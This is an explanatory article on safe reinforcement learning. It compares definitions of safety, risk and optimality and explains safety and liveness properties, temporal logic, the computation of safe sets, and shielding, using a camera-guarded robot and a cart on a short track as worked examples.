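# Safety, Risk and Optimality in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Definitions and the Cost of Safety

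## Reinforcement learning and the three words to be defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, control systems, planning and finance, and AI developers use it to bring the answers of large language models closer to what people want. In safe reinforcement learning, the program should still earn as much reward as it can, but certain events must not happen while it does so. For example, a robot must not injure anybody or wreck itself.

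Most writing on safe reinforcement learning uses the words safety, risk and optimality, but researchers have not agreed on what any of them means. The same learned behaviour can therefore count as safe under one definition and unsafe under another, and a method can appear to give up a little reward or a lot, depending on which best result it is compared with.

### The decision problem

Researchers call the learning program an agent, and everything outside its direct control the environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent can send signals to them but cannot change at will how they respond. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a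 new state.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each possible next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

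The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the charge stays low with probability β. With probability 1 − β, the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

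A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either by specifying the action or by giving each action a probability. "Search on a high charge, recharge on a low one" is a policy for the can robot. One run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and their total is the return. If a run has no natural end, the total may be infinite, so researchers usually discount each reward by multiplying it by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

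Chance enters into most runs, so the same policy can earn a great deal one day and little the next, and researchers compare policies by their averages. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the discounted return that one should expect from *s* onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

Here *S*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *R*ₜ₊ₖ₊₁ is the reward received *k* + 1 steps later, and 𝔼 with the subscript π is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, if no other policy has a higher expected return.

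If the designer knows every transition probability and reward, a computer can work out an optimal policy without trying any actions. Reinforcement learning is used when the designer doesn't know them all. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps a table that estimates the return from taking each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The estimates converge on the correct values, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

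### Where the harm comes from

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, traced the unsafe behaviour of learning agents mainly to what they optimise and how they explore.

He illustrates the trouble with optimising with an ambulance whose agent is rewarded for getting a critically injured patient to hospital as quickly as possible. The agent may well choose the shortest route and the highest legal speed. It may also brake and accelerate so abruptly that the patient gets worse, and drive without extra care through stretches of road where crashes are common. Because the reward does not account for jolts or accident black spots, this policy is optimal by the formula above even though it is dangerous.

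An obvious fix is to penalise the jolts. Mason thought this would be difficult or even infeasible, because smoothness conflicts directly with speed. That overstates the difficulty a little, since Sutton and Barto's chapter suggests such a penalty for a robot arm, a small negative reward at each step according to how jerky the motion is. Adding the penalty is easy, but someone must then decide how many seconds of delay one jolt is worth, and do the same for every other hazard on the road. Mason's more general objections to penalties are stronger. The designer must know beforehand which states are unsafe, must find a suitable size for each penalty, often by long trial and error, and may have to enlarge the state space considerably to describe a complicated requirement.

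Even a reward that leaves nothing out can produce a policy that its designer would call unsafe. The can robot receives −3 when its battery goes flat. If β is close enough to 1, the best policy is still to keep searching with a low charge and accept an occasional rescue, because the extra reward from searching outweighs the penalty on average. García and Fernández (2015) make the general point in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare but large losses.

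Exploration does harm more directly. An agent that only repeated its best action so far would never find a better one, so most algorithms also experiment. The common method, ε-greedy, is to take a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Mason set ε at 0.8 when he let a simulated robot learn to collect flags without safety constraints, which makes four actions in five random. García and Fernández say that most exploration methods ignore the risk of actions, and warn that random exploration can damage or injure the agent or things around it. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also warns of catastrophic failures during learning.

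A better reward cannot fully prevent this, because an agent without prior knowledge finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. How much this matters depends on where the agent learns. A thousand crashes in a simulator use some electricity, but one crash of a real ambulance can injure people. Mason noted that the two causes also make each other worse, since a random action can lead the agent to a dangerous shortcut that earns a high reward, and the agent then keeps using it.

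Surveys differ on whether a safe method must satisfy its constraints during training as well as deployment. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to respect safety constraints or ensure reasonable performance during learning "and/or" deployment. Under this definition, a method can count as safe even if it often violates the constraints in training, as long as the finished policy satisfies them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) requires the constraints to hold in both training and deployment.

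### Mason's three definitions

Mason started from definitions because he objected that authors often define safety ad hoc. He wrote that they call a technique safe by a criterion that suits one particular environment, though the technique may not be safe elsewhere. Three years earlier, García and Fernández had observed that safety and risk "have taken many forms" in the field.

Recent papers still define safety in different ways. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states where the current policy will keep satisfying them. An ambulance speeding towards a wall ten metres away satisfies the constraints now but will soon violate them. *SafeAdapt* (2026) calls a policy safe if, with exploration switched off, it picks a safe action wherever an unsafe one is available, so injuries during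 training do not count against it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on individuals whom a policy leaves worse off than the status quo, even though it improves the average outcome. A dispatch system that saves more patients overall but loses some whom the old system would have saved raises this concern, even if no ambulance ever crashes.

Mason took his definition of safety from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a given property. A system is safe if "under certain circumstances an undesirable event will never occur". Such events include damage to the agent or to other systems, harm to people, and breaches of legal or ethical requirements. The definition gives safety claims a fixed form that does not depend on any one environment, but the designer must still choose the event, and that choice is ad hoc. For example, a designer who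 does not consider jolts can prove an ambulance safe even though its jolts injure the patient.

The standard meaning of risk combines how likely an unintended event is with how bad its consequences are. Mason defined risk as only the probability of a safety violation. He assumed that every violation has the same consequence, mission failure, because one of the agent's core objectives is not to behave unsafely. This definition is convenient where every violation does end the mission. It fits the ambulance less well, because a hard stop and a head-on collision would each count as one violation.

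Optimality in ordinary reinforcement learning is measured by the gap between the highest expected return that any policy can achieve in the MDP and the expected return of the policy being evaluated. An optimal policy has a gap of zero. Mason observed that this measure is unfair to safe policies, because the policy with the highest return may be unsafe. He therefore compared a safe policy with the highest expected return achievable while satisfying the safety requirement. A safe policy that falls below this level has, in his words, "an avoidably diminished expected reward". The loss is avoidable because it comes from the method and goes beyond what safety requires.

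### The robot, the flags and the cameras

The thesis tests these definitions on a navigation problem that Mason adapted from a standard benchmark for learning algorithms. A robot has to find flags in a building and then reach a goal area. Mason added security cameras at four of the doorways. If a camera detects the robot, the robot is captured and the mission ends.

The robot starts in HallA. From there it can enter RoomA, which holds flag A, RoomD, which holds flag D, or HallB. RoomD leads to the goal. HallB leads to RoomB, which holds flag B, and RoomC, which holds flag C. RoomC leads to RoomE, which holds flags E and F. Cameras cover the doorways of RoomA, RoomB, RoomC and RoomE, but not the route through RoomD.

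Each camera sees less well towards the edge of its field of view, so the chance of capture depends on where in the doorway the robot crosses:

| Doorway | In direct view | In partial view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallA–RoomA | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| HallB–RoomB | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| HallB–RoomC | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RoomC–RoomE | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The robot does not know these numbers at the start and has to discover the best-hidden spots by being caught in the others. Once it has found them, the figures in the last column apply to a single crossing: 0.06 for RoomA, 0.05 for RoomB, 0.05 for RoomC and 0.07 for RoomE. RoomA, RoomB and RoomE are dead ends, so a robot that goes in for a flag must pass the same camera again on its way out.

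The robot earns 1 point for each flag it collects and 1 more for reaching the goal. It keeps the points for flags it collected before being captured. In the learning runs, Mason also gave a reward of −1 for capture. The simplified model he used to verify policies omits this penalty, so expected reward can differ between the two scoring rules.

The Markov restriction requires the state to record which flags the robot holds as well as its position. Each flag gives a reward only once, so the best move from HallB depends on the flags already collected. Six flags allow 64 combinations, and the full problem has 14,976 states. Mason's simplified model treats each room or hall as a single place and each move between neighbouring places as a single action, which reduces the number of states to 448.

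Mason asks the reader to imagine that the robot is an expensive machine on a surveillance or search-and-rescue mission. Its owners want it back, but they do not want it to behave so cautiously that it brings home almost nothing. They set two requirements:

- The robot must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.75.
- Its expected reward must be greater than 2.

Among the policies that meet both, the owners want to make the probability of reaching the goal and the expected reward as high as possible, and to see what trade-offs are available. Mason argued that ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because it maximizes one reward and cannot keep a quantity within a stated range.

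The requirements do not fit well with the thesis's initial definition of safety. Capture is clearly the undesirable event here, and under that definition it must never occur, but the owners will accept a robot that fails to reach the goal in one mission out of four.

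## Safety as an undesirable event that never happens

Mason took his definition of safety from *Systems and Software Verification*, a 2001 textbook on model checking by Bérard, Bidoit and colleagues. Model checking automatically compares a model of a system with a formal requirement. The definition was standard by then, and the textbook has a chapter on safety next to one on its counterpart, liveness.

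The terms "safety" and "liveness" go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Lamport was interested in programs whose parts run at the same time. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all.

In Lamport's first example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to *b* messages, and another process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer never falls below 0 or rises above *b*. He proved this with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no single step can make false. It therefore stays true forever, whatever order the steps come in.

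Lamport explained in a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that he was generalising two older ideas about programs, partial correctness and termination. A partially correct program never stops with a wrong answer, and a terminating program eventually stops. Partial correctness is a safety property, and even a program that runs for ever without answering satisfies it.

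### Runs, properties and bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made "something will not happen" precise in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. If a run ends, they repeat its last state forever, so once a camera catches a robot, the robot stays in the state "captured". A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set, and the same test works for a policy.

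A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run that cannot be continued in any way that meets the requirement. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives an example in which the only allowed runs are 000… and 111…. In this example, 0001 is a bad prefix because neither allowed run begins that way.

A property *P* is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix:

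$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists \alpha \text{ (a finite prefix of } \sigma) \;\; \forall \beta : \;\; \alpha\beta \notin P$$

Here σ is a run, β is any infinite sequence of states, and αβ is α followed by β. For the rule that no camera may ever catch the robot, the bad prefixes are those that include a capture. Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, and the breach is permanent, even if the owners get their robot back the next day.

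The continuations in this definition include ones that the environment could never produce. If an ambulance is speeding towards a wall and physics makes the crash unavoidable, its trajectory so far is still not a bad prefix for "never hit the wall", because the definition lets any state follow any other, including one where the ambulance is parked at the hospital. A monitor that watches for bad prefixes will therefore detect the crash only when it happens, which is too late. To warn earlier, the monitor needs a safe set computed from a model of the environment.

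### Liveness, and why most tasks need both

A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider define it as a property for which every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is a liveness property because the robot might still arrive however long it has wandered, so an observer can never conclude that it has failed. "The robot reaches the goal within 500 steps" is a safety property because an observer can tell that the robot has failed if it hasn't reached the goal by step 500.

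Most real tasks mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the decomposition can be shown without it. For any property *P*, let *P̄* be the set of runs that have no bad prefix for *P*. *P̄* is a safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* be the liveness property consisting of all runs that are either in *P* or outside *P̄*. The intersection of *P̄* and *L* is exactly *P*.

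The last step is to show that *L* is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has some continuation in *L*. If the beginning is a bad prefix for *P*, all of its continuations lie outside *P̄* and so are in *L*. If it isn't, at least one continuation is in *P*, and so in *L*.

For the robot, let *P* be "reach the goal and never be captured". Then *P̄* is "never be captured", and *L* is "either reach the goal uncaptured or be captured at some point". *L* allows capture, but *P̄* rules it out, so the two together are equivalent to *P*.

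Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states, so the split into safety and liveness is less special than it sounds. It is useful because the two parts need different proofs. An invariant is enough to prove safety, while proving liveness requires showing that some quantity, such as the number of rooms still to cross, keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

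### Writing "never" in temporal logic

Researchers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "always", **F** means "eventually" and **X** means "at the next step". *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), uses a small version of Pac-Man in which the player must collect food and avoid a ghost. The formula for this is **G**(¬ghost) ∧ **F**(food), where ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". The first half is the safety property and the second is the liveness property. For the robot among the cameras, the formula is **G**(¬captured) ∧ **F**(goal).

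To check **G**(¬captured), a monitor only needs the current state. Other requirements depend on the past. Kupferman and Vardi mention the rule that a system must never receive a message that nobody sent. In the building, for example, suppose the owners want the robot to report from HallB before it first enters RoomA. When the robot has just entered RoomA with no flags, its state is the same whether or not it has been to HallB, so no list of forbidden states can express the rule.

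Kupferman and Vardi use an operator **V** that fits this case. The formula HallB **V** ¬RoomA is true if, whenever the robot is in RoomA, it was in HallB at some earlier step. The more familiar "until" operator is too strict, because "not in RoomA until in HallB" also requires the robot to visit HallB eventually. A robot that went straight through RoomD to the goal would violate that requirement.

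The missing memory can come from a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to what it observes. Three states are enough here:

| Current automaton state | Robot is in HallB | Robot is in RoomA | Robot is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reported | Reported | Violated | Not reported |
| Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

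The designer then runs the automaton alongside the MDP and treats each pair (*s*, *q*) as one state, where *s* is the state of the MDP and *q* that of the automaton. Goodall and colleagues call the result the product MDP. If *T* gives the transition probabilities of the original model, ℓ(*s*′) lists what is true in the new state, and δ is the automaton's table, the new probabilities are:

$$T'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,\ell(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

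The robot moves as before, and the automaton tracks its status under the rule about HallB. Mason's simplified model of the building has 448 states and the automaton has three, so the product has at most 1,344 states. The rule is now a set of states to avoid, consisting of every pair whose second member is "violated".

The drawback is a larger state space, which was one of Mason's objections to penalties, although here a program can construct it. Kupferman and Vardi show that the size of an automaton that recognises every bad prefix may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They propose an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of each offending run, so it may detect the violation a few steps late. For the formulas that people naturally write, this avoids the second exponential.

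### The safety of doing nothing

A safety property without a deadline cannot require anything to happen. If the robot stands still in HallA, where there are no cameras, it will never be caught and will obey the rule about HallB, but it will earn no reward.

Idling violates some safety properties. An ambulance that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may well cause a crash, and an idle robot misses any deadline for reaching the goal. An agent can still meet the other safety requirements by idling, so a designer who wants useful work has to ask for it separately, as the robot's owners do when they require an expected reward above 2.

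The owners' two demands conflict in this case. The camera-free route through RoomD earns exactly 2 points, and every other flag lies behind a camera that may catch the robot. So no policy satisfies the owners if "never captured" is taken literally. Mason acknowledged that for some sets of requirements no safe policy exists.

For safety properties in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, requiring that a violation never happens is equivalent to requiring that it happens with probability zero. A violation needs a bad prefix, which is a finite series of steps, and if each step has positive probability, so does the whole series. This equivalence can fail for liveness properties. For example, a fair coin eventually shows heads with probability one, although an endless run of tails is conceivable. Relaxing a safety property therefore requires allowing a probability of violation above zero.

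Another common approach gives each violation a cost and limits the expected total. Goodall and colleagues object that this obscures the meaning of a rule such as "never collide", because it controls only an average and individual runs can still break the rule. Discounting adds to the problem because a policy can lower its total by delaying violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen 100 steps from now and has a cost of 1 adds less than 0.00003 to the total.

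### Under certain circumstances

Mason's definition says that the event will never occur "under certain circumstances", so a guarantee of safety holds only in those circumstances. Lamport's proof about the buffer assumes that the buffer starts empty and that reading or setting a counter is an indivisible operation. If a computer lets one process read a counter while the other is halfway through changing it, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to that computer.

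The conditions for a learning agent's safety are mostly claims about the environment. For example, the route through RoomD is safe if the cameras are where the map puts them. Goodall and colleagues rank safety guarantees by how well the environment is known. Someone who knows exactly how the safety-relevant part of the environment behaves can rule out violations altogether. A deliberately pessimistic model also gives a firm guarantee, but only up to the worst case it allows for. A model learned from data supports only a high-confidence claim or one calibrated by experiment. The consequences of an incorrect model are a large part of the cost of safety during learning.

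The qualifier is also easy to abuse. For example, any route through the building is safe under the circumstance that the cameras are off. A claim of safety is therefore not very informative without a list of its assumptions.

### Who lists the events

The formal definition puts almost no restriction on what the bad event is. Alpern and Schneider said themselves that one could not hope to prove such a definition correct, because "bad things" are not a well-defined concept. Someone has to supply the events, as Mason did with damage, harm to people, and breaches of law or ethics. A long list is no obstacle in itself, since any number of safety properties together make another safety property. The difficulty is that some items on his list have no bad prefix:

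| Requirement | Bad prefix |
|---|---|
| The robot never hits a wall | A run up to the first impact |
| Total brake wear stays below a limit | A run up to the point where a running total passes the limit |
| The driver reports each accident within 24 hours | An accident, then 24 hours without a report |
| The driver reports each accident eventually | None, since the report may still come |
| No patient fares worse than under the old dispatch system | None, since one run does not reveal how the patient would have fared |
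| Average waiting times are equal across districts | None, since the average concerns many runs |
| The ambulance drives with due care | None until somebody defines due care |

Damage and immediate injury fit the definition most easily, provided that the state includes whatever gets damaged or injured. Delayed injury is harder to fit, because the jolts that hurt a patient may show their effect days after the modelled run has ended. Some legal and ethical rules fit, such as a speed limit, but duties to act, duties of fairness and duties that rest on judgement must be rewritten to fit, and the rewriting can change what they mean. For example, "due care" might become a minimum distance from the car in front, which a careless driver can also keep. The definition Mason borrowed is therefore narrower than the list he attached to it.

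If nobody can write the events down, an agent might learn them from people's judgements. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, work from pairs of recorded runs. For each pair, the data state which run an annotator preferred and whether each run was safe. The standard tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every run a cost *C* and assumes that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

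$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_2 - C_1)}}$$

If run 2 costs one unit more, people prefer run 1 about 73% of the time.

Li and colleagues argue that this model ranks runs well but estimates their costs poorly. Costs of 1, 2 and 3 put three runs in the same order as costs of 1, 2 and 30, but the averages are 2 and 11. Real costs tend to look like the second set, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others. A model that misses the few runs with very high costs underestimates the average, so the agent takes too many risks. They therefore raise the estimated cost of every unsafe run above the safety limit, by a margin that they adjust during training.

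They compared methods on six simulated robot tasks with known true costs. Two of the tasks required the robot to navigate around obstacles, to a target or to a button:

| Method | Target: reward | Target: cost (limit 20) | Button: reward | Button: cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that is given the true costs | 23.50 | 20.70 | 8.96 | 38.25 |
| Li and colleagues | 23.41 | 18.50 | 8.73 | 37.51 |
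| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 24.26 | 26.97 | 9.01 | 50.78 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 | −2.01 | 4.26 |

The standard model exceeded the true limit in five of the six tasks. RLSF, which Reddy Chirra and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead learned to treat too much as unsafe and lost most of the reward on these two tasks.

The new method comes close to matching the agent that knows the true costs, so people's comparisons can evidently replace a written constraint. However, Li and colleagues assume that those comparisons contain no mistakes, and real annotators will make some. The agent also learns only a limit on average cost. A robot that incurs a cost of 18.5 in a typical run is within its limit, but it is far from avoiding undesirable events altogether. People still need to foresee some events, because annotators can't object to a kind of accident that appears in none of the recorded runs.

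### Other definitions of safety

García and Fernández's definition is far broader than Mason's because it counts "reasonable system performance" as well as safety constraints. They note that safety in this literature need not refer to anything physical. In many of the works they survey, the danger is only that a good policy sometimes earns a poor return. They also include the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition. The prize went to the highest total reward, and each crash greatly reduced that total, so the winner avoided crashes without needing an explicit rule against them. This breadth suits a survey, which should not leave out relevant work, but the definition doesn't give an engineer a specific property to verify.

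*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions of safety and does not choose between them. Two come from everyday usage. One is being protected from danger or unlikely to cause it, and the other is controlling known dangers to "an acceptable level of risk". Both allow an occasional accident, so they suit the robot's owners better than the definition Mason adopted.

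Another definition calls agents safe if they act, reason and generalise in accordance with human desires. This includes liveness, since people generally want the work done, so an idle robot would not count as safe. It also makes safety almost the same as good behaviour in general. One could then no longer ask how much reward an agent gives up to be safe, because the reward is part of what people desire.

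Gu and colleagues also list a definition from Moldovan and Abbeel, which requires that an agent be able to get back to each state it visits from any other state it visits, so that it can undo its errors. With this definition, nobody needs to list the bad events. But whether an agent meets it depends on what the agent could do next, which a single run does not reveal, and the definition also forbids many harmless actions. For example, the robot cannot put a flag back once it has scored the point, so it could never collect one. Mason objected more generally that a state from which an agent cannot return is not necessarily unsafe.

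The remaining definition, from Hans and colleagues, is the closest to Mason's. People label each state as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. In temporal logic this is **G**(¬unsafe). Any safety property written in linear temporal logic, including one that depends on the past, can be put in this form by using an automaton to track the relevant history.

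## Which states and actions must be avoided so that the event never happens

A safety property of the form **G**(¬unsafe) requires the agent to stay out of a set of failure states. For anything with momentum, checking before each action that it cannot lead directly into a failure state is too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes an ambulance speeding towards a wall and a car heading for a cliff. Well before it crashes, each vehicle reaches a state from which it can no longer stop in time.

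A state is doomed if it is not itself a failure but leads to failure whatever the agent does. The agent must therefore avoid doomed states as well as failures, and any action that could lead to a doomed state.

### A cart on a short track

Suppose a cart has a position *x* and a speed *v* of 0, 1 or 2. At each step, the controller changes *v* by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it between 0 and 2, and the cart then moves forward by the new *v*. The track ends after position 5, so any *x* of 6 or more is a failure. The other 18 states (*x*, *v*) run from (0,0) to (5,2).

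State (5,2) is doomed, even though the cart is still on the track. Braking reduces the speed to 1 and moves the cart to position 6, while holding the speed moves it to position 7.

This affects what the controller may do two positions earlier. At (3,1), accelerating raises the speed to 2 and takes the cart to (5,2), so the controller must not accelerate, even though the next state would not be a failure. At (3,2), holding the speed also leads to (5,2). The cart is already at its top speed, so braking is the only action left. These are the safe actions near the end of the track:

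| Position | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold, accelerate | Brake, hold |
| 3 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 4 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 5 | Hold | Brake | None |

A controller that looked only one step ahead would get two of these entries wrong, those for (3,1) and (3,2), because every other forbidden action takes the cart directly off the track.

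### Finding the safe set

For a finite model, a short algorithm finds every state that the agent must avoid:

1. Start with the set of all states that are not failures.
2. Delete each state that has no action whose every possible successor is still in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

The first pass over the cart's 18 states deletes (5,2). State (3,2) loses one of its two actions, but the cart can still brake there, so the state stays. The second pass deletes nothing, which leaves a safe set of 17 states.

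A faster cart shows why the repetition is necessary. With a top speed of 3, the first pass deletes (5,2), (5,3) and (4,3), because even braking takes the cart off the track. It keeps (3,3) because braking there leads to (5,2), which was still in the set when the pass began. The second pass deletes (3,3), and the third deletes nothing.

In symbols, let *S* be the set of states, *F* the failure states and *A*(*s*) the actions available in *s*. Let Post(*s*, *a*) be the set of possible successors, meaning every *s*′ for which the transition probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is above zero. The passes produce a shrinking series of sets:

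$$W_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a \in A(s) \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

The safe set *W* is the set at which the series stops changing. The safe actions in a state *s* of *W* are those that cannot lead out of it:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

The same set has several names. Alshiekh and colleagues use the game-theory term "winning region", *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses "viability kernel", and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues call it the maximal controlled-invariant safe set in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Goodall and colleagues compute the set on the product MDP, so the method also covers rules that depend on the past.

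The algorithm is correct. Every state in *W* has an action that keeps the agent in *W*, so the agent can take such an action at every step and never fail. From a deleted state, every action may move the agent to a failure state or to a state deleted in an earlier pass. By induction, a state deleted in pass *k* can lead to failure within *k* steps under any policy.

Stopping early is dangerous because the set that remains after *k* passes contains the states from which the agent can be sure of avoiding failure for *k* steps, and from some of them it may be unable to avoid failure at step *k* + 1. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which uses the same mathematics, notes that these intermediate sets approximate the true one from above. A set that is too small is still safe if the agent can always stay inside it, and *W* is the union of all such sets. For example, the cart could never exceed a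 speed of 1. That rule gives a valid set of 12 states, which a designer can check by hand, but it makes the cart slower than it needs to be.

The algorithm always finishes on a finite model, since every pass except the last deletes at least one state. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) includes a version of this argument that the proof checker Lean has verified. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the algorithm that works backwards from the failure states and re-examines only the states that lead to a deleted state, rather than rescanning them all in each pass. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

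### Why the probabilities drop out

The algorithm uses transition probabilities only to check whether they are above zero. Any violation that can happen in a finite MDP has a positive probability, so the risk is zero only if no possible path leads to a violation, and that depends only on which transitions are possible. Könighofer and colleagues likewise ignore the exact probabilities by turning the MDP into a two-player game, in which the agent chooses an action and an opponent then picks the possible outcome that is worst for the agent.

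One advantage is that the designer needs to know very little. If a flat battery counts as a failure for the can-collecting robot, waiting and recharging are safe, and searching on a low charge is unsafe for every β below 1, so the designer doesn't have to estimate β.

The disadvantage is extreme caution. Suppose each attempt to brake has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the cart's speed unchanged. At (5,1), braking might now leave the cart moving, so the first pass deletes that state. The next pass deletes (4,1), because the cart could move on from there to (5,1), and so on back to the start of the track. Only the six states with a speed of 0 remain, and the only safe action in them is to stay put. The algorithm treats (0,1) exactly as it treats (5,2), even though the cart would crash from (0,1) only if its brakes failed six times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁶.

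Mason's building gives a similar result if capture is the failure. As long as the robot may stand still, the algorithm deletes none of the states in which the robot is free, because even in a dead end behind a camera it could stay there forever. But every crossing of a guarded doorway is unsafe, so the best-hidden spot, with a 0.05 chance of capture, is ruled out along with direct view of the camera. The robot can still take the route through RoomD and wander to some extent between the halls.

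*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which this caution lengthened a simulated drone's route. The drone had to fly past buildings to deliver a package, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. When the shield allowed no risk over the next 20 steps, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building, whereas shields with a small risk threshold let it fly through the gap between two buildings.

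Still, ignoring small probabilities is not obviously better. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each braking step has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million steps, so a guarantee that the event never happens has to account for it.

### When the safe set is empty or leaves out the start

The algorithm may delete every state. This would happen if the cart's speed could not fall below 1, because the cart would eventually run off the track from any position. Even a large safe set is useless to an agent that starts outside it, such as a cart whose first state is (5,2). *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from such states and considers only runs that begin in the safe set. Goodall and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Oh and colleagues.

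The assumption is reasonable for a proof, but an engineer has to check it. If it fails, no learning algorithm will help, because the problem lies in the requirement or the machine. The engineer can fit better brakes, choose another starting state or weaken the requirement. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes a common way to weaken it, which is to require only "legal" or "passive" safety. Unavoidable violations that others cause then no longer count against the agent. For example, a parked ambulance that another driver hits would be safe in this sense.

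An agent can also end up outside the safe set during operation, for instance because the model was wrong about a slippery floor. It then needs a fallback, such as braking or landing. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe software that allows only the lowest-risk actions when no action is acceptable. For the cart with unreliable brakes at (3,2), this means braking, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash, while holding the speed makes a crash certain. At (5,2), all the actions are equally bad, so the fallback cannot reduce the risk.

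### How a shield uses the safe set

A shield restricts the agent to the safe actions. Designers usually compute it before training starts. Alshiekh and colleagues put it in one of two places.

A shield that acts before the agent chooses gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. At (3,1), the list is "brake, hold". The learning algorithm has to be able to accept such a list, and Könighofer and colleagues mention that several common algorithms have versions that do.

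A shield placed after the choice lets the agent propose anything and steps in only if the proposal is unsafe:

$$f(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \text{some } a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent proposes to accelerate at (3,1), the shield could substitute braking, a fixed emergency action, or holding the speed, the safe action closest to the proposal. Krasowski and colleagues call these methods replacement and projection, respectively, and call the first kind of shield masking. They compared all three on simulated tasks, including keeping a quadrotor stable. All three prevented violations, and replacement, the simplest, gave the best learning results on average across five learning algorithms. These results may not carry over from small control problems to a robot with a long mission.

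When the shield replaces an action, the learner must credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate at (3,1), but the shield makes the cart brake, and the agent receives a reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to braking, the action the shield carried out. Oh and colleagues instead treat the shield as part of the environment, so the agent may learn that accelerating at (3,1) has good results. This is harmless while the shield stays in place, but without it the cart would run off the track. Their theorem about optimal learning relies on using the same shield after training.

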